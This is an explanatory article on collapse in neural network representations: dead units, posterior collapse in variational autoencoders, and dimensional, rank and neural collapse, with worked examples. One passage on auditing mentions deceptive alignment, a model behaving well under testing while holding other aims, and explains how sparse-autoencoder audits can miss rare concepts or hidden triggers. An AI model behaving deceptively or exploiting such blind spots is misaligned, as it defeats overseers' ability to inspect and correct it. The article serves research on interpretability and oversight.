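# Harmless and harmful collapse in learned representations

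## How a learned representation loses capacity

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its answer from them. Training often leaves part of these lists unused. Some numbers stay at zero whatever the input, others hardly vary, and inputs that once had clearly different lists end up with nearly identical ones. Researchers use the word "collapse" for any loss of used capacity, whether or not it is harmful.

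Two small hypothetical networks each represent incident reports from chemical plants with four numbers. In network A, three of the numbers vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the fourth is a copy of the third. Network B has the same three independent numbers, but its fourth is a hazard marker that equals 1 when a report describes two particular chemicals stored side by side, which happens in about one report in ten thousand, and 0 otherwise. Training then fixes the fourth number at 0 in both networks. Network A loses no information, because the third number still contains everything the copy did, but network B can no longer separate the dangerous reports from the rest. The usual statistics are the same for both networks, with one silent unit in four and three directions of equal variation.

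The loss in network A is harmless because people can still use the representation to answer every question they need to, as well as before, but the loss in network B is harmful because the representation no longer contains the answer to one of those questions. Most of the disagreement about collapse is about how often real networks resemble each of these two, and which measurements can tell them apart.

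### What a layer computes

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer's outputs for one input form a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. A layer of 128 units represents each input as a point in a 128-dimensional space.

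A property of the input need not sit in a single unit. It can correspond to a direction in the space, that is, to a weighted combination of many units, so a count of silent units misses some of the unused capacity. The covariance matrix catches more of it. For representations z₁ to z_N with average z̄, the matrix is

C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C are the variances of the individual units, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of units. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, all inputs have the same value along that direction. The rank of C is the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

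None of this shows what the variation encodes, so researchers use a probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations of inputs with known properties, train a simple classifier to predict one property from them, and test it on new inputs. A hazard probe on network B would succeed before the loss and do no better than guessing afterwards, while every probe on network A would work as well after the loss as before. A probe can therefore distinguish the two cases, but only for a property that researchers thought to test and have labelled examples of.

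### Five forms of collapse

A dead unit outputs zero on every input tested. With a ReLU, this happens when the weighted sum never rises above zero. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defined a looser category, the dormant unit, in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of networks that learn by trial and error, many of them on video games. A unit's score is its average absolute output over the inputs, divided by the mean of that average across all units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Setting τ to 0 picks out the dead units. Setting it to 0.1, as they did in most of their experiments on resetting dormant units, also picks out units whose average absolute output is at most a tenth of the layer's mean.

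A marker that is zero on every input tested may still work on other inputs. Before its loss, the hazard marker in network B is zero on 9,999 reports out of 10,000. A researcher who checked it on a random thousand reports would have about a nine in ten chance of seeing only zeros and declaring it dead while it still worked.

Posterior collapse belongs to a particular kind of network. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. Each coordinate of the code is a latent. In a variational autoencoder the code is noisy. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve that these two numbers describe. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and charges every latent for departing from a fixed prior distribution, usually the bell curve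 with mean 0 and variance 1. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, write the charge for one latent, averaged over inputs (E), as

½ (E[μ²] + E[σ²] − E[ln σ²] − 1)

The KL penalty on a latent falls to zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input. The latent's distribution then matches the prior, and the decoder gets only noise from it. This can happen to every latent, but more often it happens to some while others stay informative. Clapham and colleagues use the term "posterior collapse" only when every latent is affected, but looser usage covers both cases.

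The standard test for a collapsed latent is the active-units rule from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). A latent counts as active if the variance of its mean μ across inputs exceeds 0.01. Burda and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with 50 latents on images of handwritten digits, and 19 were active. The exact value of this seemingly arbitrary threshold hardly matters in practice, because live and collapsed latents fall into two groups with a very wide gap between them. At least one later paper used 0.02. Clapham and colleagues trained 180 autoencoders, of which 96 showed such a split, and in those 96 the rule disagreed with a separately calibrated criterion on fewer than 1% of latents.

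The rule measures how much a latent varies, regardless of what the variation encodes, so it can miss latents that encode rare concepts. Suppose a latent's mean is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the others. Its variance is p(1 − p), which falls below the 0.01 threshold when p is below about 1%. The rule would therefore classify a latent as inactive even if it perfectly detected a hazard present in one of every ten thousand inputs.

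In dimensional collapse, representations occupy only a few of the directions available to them. Much of the work on it concerns contrastive learning, which trains image networks without labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar vectors and to push the vectors of other images away. Without the pushing, the network could satisfy the objective by giving every image the same vector, which researchers call complete collapse.

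The pushing does not spread the vectors over every direction. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, a well-known contrastive model, on the ImageNet photograph collection and computed the covariance of its 128-number output vectors on images held out from training. Some of the 128 eigenvalues dropped to zero. They attribute this to strong alterations of the images and to the tendency of multi-layer networks to find low-rank solutions.

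In real data few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the plain rank is a poor measure of this. Rounding error alone can change it drastically, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, point out. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) adds that the plain rank counts every direction above a tolerance and leaves open how broadly the variance is spread over them. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, measures the spread. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then compute

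effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negative of the sum is the entropy of the shares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the result is K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

If four eigenvalues each have a 0.25 share of the total, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large share contributes 0.97 × 0.0305 = 0.030 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046. The entropy is then 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. The formal rank is still 4, because all four eigenvalues are above zero.

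Papers compute effective rank in different ways. Garrido and colleagues normalise the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots reduces the ratio of large values to small ones, so the same lopsided example gives about 2.2. Another measure, the stable rank, divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one and gives 1.03. Readers therefore need to check the formulas before comparing effective ranks from different papers.

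In the chemical plant networks, the harmless loss changes the effective rank far more than the harmful one does, and in the direction that looks like an improvement. Before its loss, network A has eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and 0, because the copy doubles the variance along one direction, and its effective rank is 2.83. Removing the copy raises the effective rank to 3. In network B, the hazard marker has a variance of only 0.0001, and losing it lowers the effective rank from 3.001 to 3.

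Rank collapse is a loss of rank with depth, best known from transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Its attention step replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens, and repeated averaging makes the vectors alike. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves how quickly this happens in a network that contains only attention. It bounds the size of the residual, which is what remains of the token vectors after subtracting the single vector that best fits all of them. Up to a constant, each layer cubes this bound. With that constant set to 1, a residual of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and a hundred-millionth after three. The residual shrinks this fast because the averaging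 weights depend on differences between tokens. Tokens that have grown similar also receive similar weights, so the next average brings them even closer.

Working transformers mostly avoid this collapse because skip connections add each layer's input to its output, which preserves each token's own vector. But they may not avoid it entirely. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 and in image transformers, some groups of tokens have a mutual cosine similarity of 1 while other tokens remain distinct. It calls this partial rank collapse.

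Two criteria for rank collapse are in recent use. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, use token alignment, the average correlation over all pairs of different tokens:

τ = (1 / S(S − 1)) Σ ρᵢⱼ

Here S is the number of tokens and ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between token vectors i and j. Full collapse corresponds to τ = 1. The formula does not subtract the average vector first, so a large component shared by all tokens pushes τ towards 1 even if the tokens still differ around it. *Force without transmission* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) subtracts the average, computes the stable rank of what remains, and counts a network as collapsed when that rank is below 1.5. Hofmann and Mäder produced such collapses by cutting the skip connections of small language models to 2% of their normal strength. The collapse was harmful, leaving the models with a prediction loss of 7.55 to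 7.63 nats, compared with 7.64 for a model that uses only token frequencies.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed neural collapse in image classifiers that they kept training after the classifiers had stopped making errors on their training images. Across seven datasets and three network designs, the last-layer representations of each class shrank towards their average. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another. Ten classes arranged this way occupy nine dimensions, however wide the layer is.

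The usual measure of the shrinkage compares two covariance matrices. W is the covariance of representations around their own class average, and B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. For C classes, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the measure as

NC1 = trace(W B⁺) / C

where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, a version of the inverse that also exists when B lacks full rank. Take two classes whose averages lie at −1 and +1 on one axis, each with a variance of 0.01 around its average. Then W is 0.01, B is 1 and NC1 is 0.005. As neural collapse proceeds, NC1 tends to zero. It is a ratio, so a tiny value means that the spread within classes is small compared with the distance between them. Whether that small spread still has structure is a separate matter.

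### Loss in the model and loss in the reading tool

All five forms describe a network's own representations. Somebody who wants to know what a large model represents rarely reads these directly, however, because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

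x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary directions, b is a constant vector, and the f's are the latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Ideally each latent stands for one recognisable concept.

A concept can therefore be missing from the dictionary for two reasons. The model may have lost it, in which case no method could recover it from that layer, or the model may still represent it while the dictionary has no direction for it. The second failure could easily happen with Network B in its healthy state. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's four numbers reduces its average error by capturing variance, and the hazard marker accounts for about one part in thirty thousand of the total. A dictionary that left out the hazard would have almost the same average error as one that included it.

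According to *TIDE* (2026), rare tokens in language models end up with short, noisy embeddings (the vectors with which the model starts its computation) because too little gradient reaches them in training. This may be a loss in the model itself, rather than in a tool used to read it. Sparse autoencoders, which are reading tools, have their own defects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list dead and duplicated features in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A dead latent in a sparse autoencoder is not a dead unit in the model, but the two kinds of loss can interact. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) presents the low effective rank of attention outputs as a difficulty for sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

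If the layer still encodes the concept but the tool missed it, a larger dictionary or a probe trained to detect that concept may find it in the same activations. If the layer has lost the concept, better tools for that layer won't help, and the remaining options are to read an earlier layer or change how the model is trained.

### What an auditor needs from a representation

The distinction matters most to auditors, the people or systems that examine a model for dangerous knowledge, aims or behaviour. They do this partly by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while it has other aims. Auditors therefore also examine the model's internals, using probes for properties they can name in advance and sparse autoencoders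 for those they cannot.

Auditors often look for things that are rare in text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. A statistic that averages over inputs gives these rare cases correspondingly little weight, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The result is good news if the model never represents the concept, but if only the dictionary used in the search lacks it, the auditor has cleared a model that still has the knowledge.

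How worrying collapse is for this work depends on which of three views is right. The first is that collapse is damage that training should prevent, because a network that uses fewer directions can express less and learn less. The second is that collapse removes what the task does not need and leaves a representation that is as good as before or better. The third is that neither view is right in general, because the same collapse can be harmless for one later question and harmful for another.

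## The view that collapse is damage

Researchers who try to prevent collapse mostly train networks without knowing all the tasks they will be used for. An image network that learned without labels may later have to classify satellite photographs or count objects, and a network that keeps learning will face tasks that don't exist yet. Later tasks cannot use a direction that the network has stopped using, and the training objective may not reveal the collapse, because a collapsed network can still score well on it. On this view, collapse is damage even when current results look fine, so it is safest to keep units active and rank high throughout training.

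### How contrastive training loses directions

Jing and colleagues derived two causes of dimensional collapse in simplified contrastive models. The first model is a single linear layer that turns an input x into z = Wx. Its second copy of each input is x plus random noise, which stands in for cropping or recolouring a photograph. The loss is InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rate

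dW/dt = WX, where X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between inputs, Σ₁ is a weighted covariance of the differences between two copies of the same input, and X is Σ₀ − Σ₁. If X stays fixed, training for time t multiplies the weights along each eigenvector of X by e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. If inputs vary by 1 along an eigenvector of X and the noise varies by 0.4, λ is 0.6 and the weights grow. If the noise varies by 1.5 instead, λ is −0.5, and less than 1% of the original weight remains after ten units of time.

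The layer therefore drops any property that the alterations change more than it varies across the data. This makes sense for matching copies, because a scrambled property doesn't help match them. But if heavy recolouring made a network drop colour, it would do worse on a later task that depended on colour. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16 directions of equal variance and noise in eight of them. Strong noise made some of the weight matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) vanish. They caution that in nonlinear networks, what counts as "strong" depends on more complicated properties of the alterations and on the network's capacity.

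The second cause needs no strong alterations, only a second layer, so that z = W₂W₁x. Now every eigenvalue of X is positive, and a single layer would keep every direction. With two layers, training first rotates the matrices until their principal directions line up. Each direction then has one singular value in each layer, s₁ and s₂, and these grow together:

ds₁/dt = c s₁s₂² and ds₂/dt = c s₂s₁²

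Here c is the variance of the data minus the variance of the noise along that direction. Larger singular values grow much faster, so directions that start small fall behind. Suppose c = 1 throughout, with one pair of singular values starting at 1 and another at 0.1. By time 0.495 the first pair has reached 10, while the second has only reached 0.1005. The ratio between them has grown from 10 to about 100, and because output variance depends on the fourth power of these values, the ratio of variances has grown from ten thousand to roughly a hundred million. In a single layer with the same c, both values would have grown by the same factor. The weak direction never shrinks in this model, but it ends up with a negligible share of the variance, so the effective rank falls. A later section covers Ziyin and colleagues' argument against Jing and colleagues' account.

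Some newer networks have no term that pushes different inputs apart. A joint-embedding predictive architecture receives part of an input and predicts the vector that a second, slowly updated encoder gives to the whole. Complete collapse would satisfy this objective perfectly. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues analysed how such a network behaves when its weights are close to that collapsed state. Each direction has a driving strength γ and a decay strength σ, and its growth rate r solves

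r² + (β + σ)r + β(σ − γ) = 0

where β is the speed at which the second encoder follows the first. With β and σ both 1, a γ of 0.5 gives two negative rates, so the direction dies out, and a γ of 2 gives a positive rate of 0.41, so it grows. The number of directions in which drive exceeds decay limits the rank that can emerge. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the boundary in more than 800 configurations on tabular data. They also designed a predictor that starts close to copying its input, and it raised both effective rank and accuracy on tables and images. That is what the damage view would expect, although a new predictor changes more about training than the rank.

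### The projector

The usual defence against collapse in contrastive learning is a projector, a small network between the encoder and the loss. After training, researchers discard it and use the encoder's output. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with and without a projector, then fitted a linear probe to the encoder's 2,048 output numbers. Without a projector, many directions in the encoder's output collapsed and accuracy was 51.5%. A linear projector raised accuracy to 61.1%, and a two-layer nonlinear one raised it to 66.5%.

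The gain from a projector did not come from keeping the rank high all the way to the loss. When Jing and colleagues restricted the projector to an orthogonal matrix, which cannot lose rank, accuracy was 52.2%, hardly better than with no projector. A fixed low-rank projector reached 62.3%. They also tried DirectCLR, which has no trainable projector and applies the loss to only one part of the encoder's output vector, and it reached 62.7%. The rest of the vector still became useful because a skip connection carries features into it from an earlier layer that receives a full training signal. It seems that the contrastive loss removes directions from the layer next to it, and that a projector protects the encoder by losing directions in its place. Jing and colleagues say that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector works.

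More recent measurements fit this account. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), Manna, Mandal and colleagues compared the spectra of neighbouring layers on three image datasets. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapsed, but the layer before it had almost the same spectrum as in a network with a projector. With a projector, the low eigenvalues appeared in the projector's last layer. They also proved that when the inputs to a linear layer vary in every direction, an output direction can have zero variance only if the weights cancel it. In the networks without a projector, some channels of the last layer did have weights close to zero.

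This suggested a simple repair. Manna and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the rows of the weight matrix orthogonal and of equal length, but only in the last layer. On ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes, this raised accuracy without a projector from 45.82% to 46.82%, while a similar penalty on the whole encoder lowered it to 44.68%. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the last-layer penalty raised accuracy from 56.3% to 57.5% with a projector, but only from 52.8% to 53.1% without one. The penalty therefore recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy that a projector adds on CIFAR-100, though it recovered more than a third on the easier CIFAR-10. Either the repair was incomplete or the projector does something besides preserving rank.

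In a cruder experiment in the same work, Manna and colleagues limited the rank directly by holding some of the encoder's 512 outputs at zero during training, without a projector. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.5% with 480 outputs free, 52.2% with 400 and 49.4% with 200. Removing directions lowered accuracy, as the view predicts, but removing the first hundred or so made very little difference.

### Rank as a forecast of accuracy

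If a lower rank means a worse representation, researchers should be able to pick the better of two networks without labels. RankMe, the method of Garrido and colleagues, does this by computing the effective rank of the projector's outputs for 25,600 training images. It needs no extra training or settings.

The theoretical argument starts from the linear probe, which multiplies the representation by a matrix. Multiplication cannot add rank, and the probe's constant term adds at most one. If there are 100 equally common classes, each with a column of ones and zeros marking its examples, a probe on a representation of rank 50 must leave almost half of the sum of squares in these columns unexplained. This bound applies to fitting the columns exactly, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, so it may make far fewer mistakes than the bound suggests. Garrido and colleagues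 conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. A yes-or-no question has only two classes, so by this reasoning the number of surviving directions soon stops mattering, and accuracy depends on which directions survive.

The RankMe paper tested its measure of rank on 110 models from five training methods, all with the same encoder design, and used a linear probe to measure accuracy on 11 datasets. Models trained with the same method differed in settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms. Accuracy generally rose with rank, most clearly for a method called DINO. The pattern also held when a three-layer network or a nearest-neighbour classifier replaced the linear probe.

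The practical test was to choose one setting at a time by taking the run with the highest rank. On average, accuracy was less than half a point lower than when settings were chosen by labelled ImageNet accuracy. This is impressive for a method that needs no labels, and it is probably the best evidence that rank tracks something useful across ordinary training runs. Some losses were larger, however. On a dataset of car models, one setting chosen by rank gave 51.1% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the setting chosen by labels.

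Garrido and colleagues note that a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, since some of their models had full rank and poor accuracy. They advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method, because factors other than rank also affect accuracy. They report correlations above 0.99, but these are between the ranks of one model's outputs on different datasets, so they do not show how closely rank predicts accuracy.

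### Collapse with depth

RankMe compares networks that all work to some degree. Hofmann and Mäder asked whether a transformer can recover from rank collapse, which leaves it barely able to predict text.

Their language models had 12 or 24 layers and 9 or 11 million parameters. The skip connections ran at full strength for 1,500 steps, then weakened to 2% of full strength by step 3,000. Ten networks collapsed, and two of them recovered almost immediately. Hofmann and Mäder saved the other eight and trained copies of each for another 4,000 steps under different treatments. They then repeated the study with ten new networks.

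None of the 18 untreated copies recovered, defined as regaining half the healthy rank. In the collapsed networks, each token attended almost equally to all the others. The normalised entropy of attention was 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfectly uniform, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks.

Hofmann and Mäder next tried adding terms to the loss that reward a higher rank or penalise similar tokens. No such term restored the rank in any network, even at ten times the original strength. The gradient of one term was about 9% as large as that of the prediction task, so it was not negligible. But to separate the tokens again, the network has to change the query and key weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, and almost no gradient reaches those weights once the tokens are alike. If two tokens both have the value 3, for example, their average is 3 whether they are weighted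 equally or nine to one, so changing the attention has no effect. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the task gradient on the query and key weights was below one millionth in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks.

Only reversing the cause of the collapse worked. All 18 networks regained their rank when Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connections. Recovery required far stronger connections than the 2% to 3% of normal strength at which the networks had collapsed, and the 24-layer networks recovered only at full strength. Waiting also made recovery harder. Suddenly returning the connections to 30% strength rescued four of the five 24-layer networks in the main study when done immediately, but none when done 500 steps later.

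This is strong evidence for the damage view, since the collapse ruined the network's function and training could not undo it. But the same experiments also show that a network can regain its rank without fully regaining its function. Every network whose rank recovered after the skip connections returned still had a prediction loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above a healthy network's, perhaps partly because it had lost training time. In another test, Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connections intact and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The rank fell below the collapse threshold within ten steps and later recovered without intervention in all eight networks, but their losses ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats too high. The main collapse was also artificial. With normal skip connections, neither heavy weight decay nor very large starting weights caused a collapse, so ordinary transformers may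 rarely collapse this way.

### Networks that stop learning

A collapsed network may perform its current task well and still be unable to learn the next one. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) describe loss of plasticity as the state in which a trained network can no longer learn new information as effectively as an untrained network of the same design. This differs from forgetting, because the network may still perform its old tasks perfectly.

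Sokar and colleagues connected loss of plasticity to dormant units in 2023 and proposed resetting those units during training. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues used experiments on long sequences of tasks to link it to falling effective rank as well. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing units that contribute little. These studies made dead units and low rank the standard symptoms of lost plasticity, though neither necessarily causes it.

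Joudaki and colleagues explain how gradient descent can leave units trapped, either dead or duplicated. The gradient on a unit's incoming weights includes the slope of the unit's activation function as a factor. A ReLU whose weighted sum is negative on every input has a slope of zero, so its incoming weights don't change, and it stays dead for as long as its inputs keep the sum negative. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they remain duplicates after every update. Joudaki and colleagues prove this for ordinary gradient descent and a broader class of duplicates, and say that the result extends to common variants such as Adam. To test it, they trained a small network, built a wider one out of duplicates of its units, and trained both further. The wider network could still do only what the small one could. In their simplest networks, however,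 one step with added noise of 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating the duplicates.

The proof extends the damage view to losses that look harmless. Network A in the chemical plant example lost only a copy of another number, but by Joudaki and colleagues' reasoning, later training may be unable to use the capacity of a dead or duplicated unit. They argue that the compression that helps a network generalise on its current task also drives it towards these traps.

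Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, look for the cause of plasticity loss in the curvature of the loss function. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along different directions in weight space. In a simplified linear model, each training step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is an eigenvalue closely related to this curvature. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps leave 0.004% of the error when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 0.01. A network with few large eigenvalues can therefore learn a new task within its allotted steps only if the errors lie along those few directions.

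In networks that learned hundreds of two-class ImageNet tasks in a row with ordinary training, the curvature spectrum was broad at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated eigenvalues were clearly different from zero. Networks with more curved directions at the start of a task reached higher accuracy on it. Curvature can be related to representations through an approximation in which a layer's curvature is the Kronecker product of two covariance matrices, one of the layer's inputs and one of its gradients. The rank of this product is the product of the two ranks, so halving the rank of the inputs halves the number of curved directions. This result is only as accurate as the approximation, which treats inputs and gradients as independent.

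Prakash and colleagues then trained networks with two penalties, one on large weights and one on low effective rank. The combination preserved plasticity in all four of their settings, three with images and one with a simulated walking robot. The rank penalty alone failed in all four, so a higher rank was not enough to keep the networks able to learn. The weight penalty alone provided most of the benefit, failing only on the ImageNet tasks, where adding the rank penalty helped.

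*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) provides the most direct figures on dead units. It compares activation functions, the fixed functions that units apply to their weighted sums, in one small image network trained on CIFAR-100. Unlike ReLU, its "leaky" variants have a small positive slope for negative sums, so their units keep receiving a gradient. ReLU reached 72.1% accuracy and the best leaky variant 73.7% when the network learned all the classes at once, compared with 24.4% and 33.0% when it learned them in stages.

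Lillo and Cheney then varied the slope. As it approached zero, about 45% of units became inactive, and the share of dead units correlated with accuracy at −0.51. They counted a unit as dead if it was stuck on a flat part of its activation function or contributed negligibly to its layer, a looser definition than zero output on every input. The correlation is substantial, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. It also comes from comparing different activation functions, whose shape may affect accuracy in other ways. If dead units do harm by reducing the network's gradient, their share should also correlate strongly with gradient size, but that correlation was only −0.11.

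Accuracy also fell as the slope approached 1, even though almost no units were dead. Training became unstable there, with sudden jumps in both curvature and the effective rank of the gradients. The best slopes lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

### What the view predicts

If collapse is damage, then whatever the mechanism, networks with fewer live units or a lower rank should work worse than others with the same design and training data, either on their present task or on the next one, and restoring the lost capacity should help. This prediction depends on how much capacity remains, not on what it encodes, so it is the same for both chemical plant networks, although only network B can no longer flag the dangerous reports. A defender of this view can answer that network A is damaged too, because it has lost room to learn. Networks that work well with most of their units dead are harder to explain,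 and a later section examines them.

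## The view that collapse removes what is not needed

Designers choose the width of a layer before they know how much the data will need, and they usually choose a large one. If a network has 50 latents and the data support only 20 useful ones, the other 30 have nothing to encode, so nothing is lost if training switches them off. On this view, most collapse shrinks a network to the size its task requires. The clearest argument for this view comes from a model simple enough to solve on paper.

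### When a latent is worth its cost

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied variational autoencoders with a linear encoder and decoder. They proved that the best such decoder uses the principal directions of the data, one per latent, so checking one direction at a time is enough to find out which latents collapse.

Suppose the data are centred on zero and have variance λ along one direction. The encoder turns a value x into a code z = wx plus random noise of variance s². The decoder outputs uz, and the model assumes that the true value differs from uz by noise of a fixed variance σ². If β is the weight on the prior term, the average loss for this direction, leaving out a constant, is

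L = [(1 − uw)²λ + u²s²] / 2σ² + (β/2)(w²λ + s² − ln s² − 1)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, which comes partly from imperfect scaling and partly from the noise in the code. The second part is the KL penalty, with w²λ as the average squared mean of the latent. For any given u, the loss is lowest when

w = u / (u² + βσ²) and s² = βσ² / (u² + βσ²)

Putting these back into the loss and writing D for u² + βσ² leaves

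L = (β/2)(λ/D + ln D) + constant

This expression is lowest at D = λ, but u² cannot be negative, so D cannot be smaller than βσ². If λ > βσ², the best decoder weight satisfies u² = λ − βσ². If λ ≤ βσ², the best u is 0, which gives w = 0 and s² = 1. The latent then matches the prior exactly and has collapsed.

With β = 1, this is the solution that Lucas and colleagues use. A latent then collapses when the data's variance along its direction is smaller than the variance of the assumed noise. Wang and Ziyin (2022) derived the threshold for general β in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*. They found that fixing s² at the prior's variance does not change the threshold, and that the threshold does not depend on the prior's width.

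In an example with three directions of variance 1, 0.1 and 0.005, a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 1, the first two latents stay active, with u² equal to 0.99 and 0.09, and the third collapses. Less than half a percent of the total variance is lost through this collapse. Keeping the third latent active with u² = 0.005 would raise the loss by 0.12 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), because the extra penalty would exceed the gain in accuracy.

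The calculation supports the surplus view, but what counts as surplus depends on two numbers that a researcher chooses. With the same data, raising β to 20 moves the threshold to 0.2 and the second latent collapses too, while lowering β to 0.1 moves the threshold to 0.001 and none of the three latents collapses. A direction with little variance may also encode something rare, which a later section covers.

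Lucas and colleagues recommend learning the noise variance along with the model's other parameters. Its best value is the average variance of the directions that the model leaves out. With two latents for the three directions above, that is 0.005, and neither latent collapses. Wang and Ziyin reply that this does not always prevent collapse, which can occur or fail to occur whether the noise is learned or fixed. For example, if the data vary equally in every direction, the learned noise variance equals the variance of each direction, and every latent collapses.

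The two papers also differ on the cause. Many researchers had blamed the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, the approximate objective that variational autoencoders maximise in place of the exact likelihood. Lucas and colleagues proved that in the linear case the ELBO adds no local maxima that the exact likelihood lacks, so a model trained on the exact likelihood can get stuck in the same collapsed solutions. Wang and Ziyin trace collapse to the part of the KL penalty that pulls the latent's mean towards zero.

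The analysis also covers models that predict a separate target from the input. In these models, the threshold applies to how strongly an input direction is related to the target, after rescaling the input to have equal variance in all directions. A direction with large variance but no relation to the target therefore also collapses, as expected if collapse discards what the task does not use.

### What collapsed latents contribute

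Real variational autoencoders are not linear, but researchers can delete their collapsed latents and see what changes. Burda and colleagues did this for every model they had trained, and the test log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a new image) changed by less than 0.06 nats. For comparison, the digit model described earlier scored about −86.8 nats. Giving the models more latents did not increase the number that were active, so the limit did not come from having too few latents.

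The deletion test only measures what collapsed latents contribute to the finished model, and results in the same paper show that the digit model could use more latents than its original objective kept active. Burda and colleagues continued training that model with a different objective, which draws 50 codes per image and penalises a poor draw less heavily. The number of active latents rose from 19 to 22, and the log-likelihood improved by 1.88 nats. When they switched a model from the new objective to the old one, it lost two of its 25 active latents and its log-likelihood fell by 1.24 nats. The extra latents may not account for all of the difference in scores. A tiny effect on likelihood also does not prove that collapsed latents are empty, and a later section covers a 2026 finding that they still carry content.

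Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, explain posterior collapse without comparing signal with noise. They call a latent non-identifiable if the fitted model gives the data the same probability whatever value the latent takes. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of a latent z after seeing data x is

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) p(x | z)

If p(x | z) is the same for every z, the data give no reason to favour one value of z over another, so the posterior equals the prior. The converse also holds, so collapse and non-identifiability are the same condition. In the linear model, for example, a decoder weight of 0 makes the output independent of the latent.

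The theorem also shows that a latent can collapse even when the data contain exactly the structure it was meant to capture. Wang and colleagues consider 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. Their model has a two-valued latent for cluster membership and a very flexible decoder. In one fit, each value of the latent corresponds to one cluster. In another, both values produce the whole dataset because the decoder generates the two clusters by itself. Both fits reach the highest possible likelihood, but in the second the latent has collapsed, and the model gives each point a 50% chance of belonging to either cluster.

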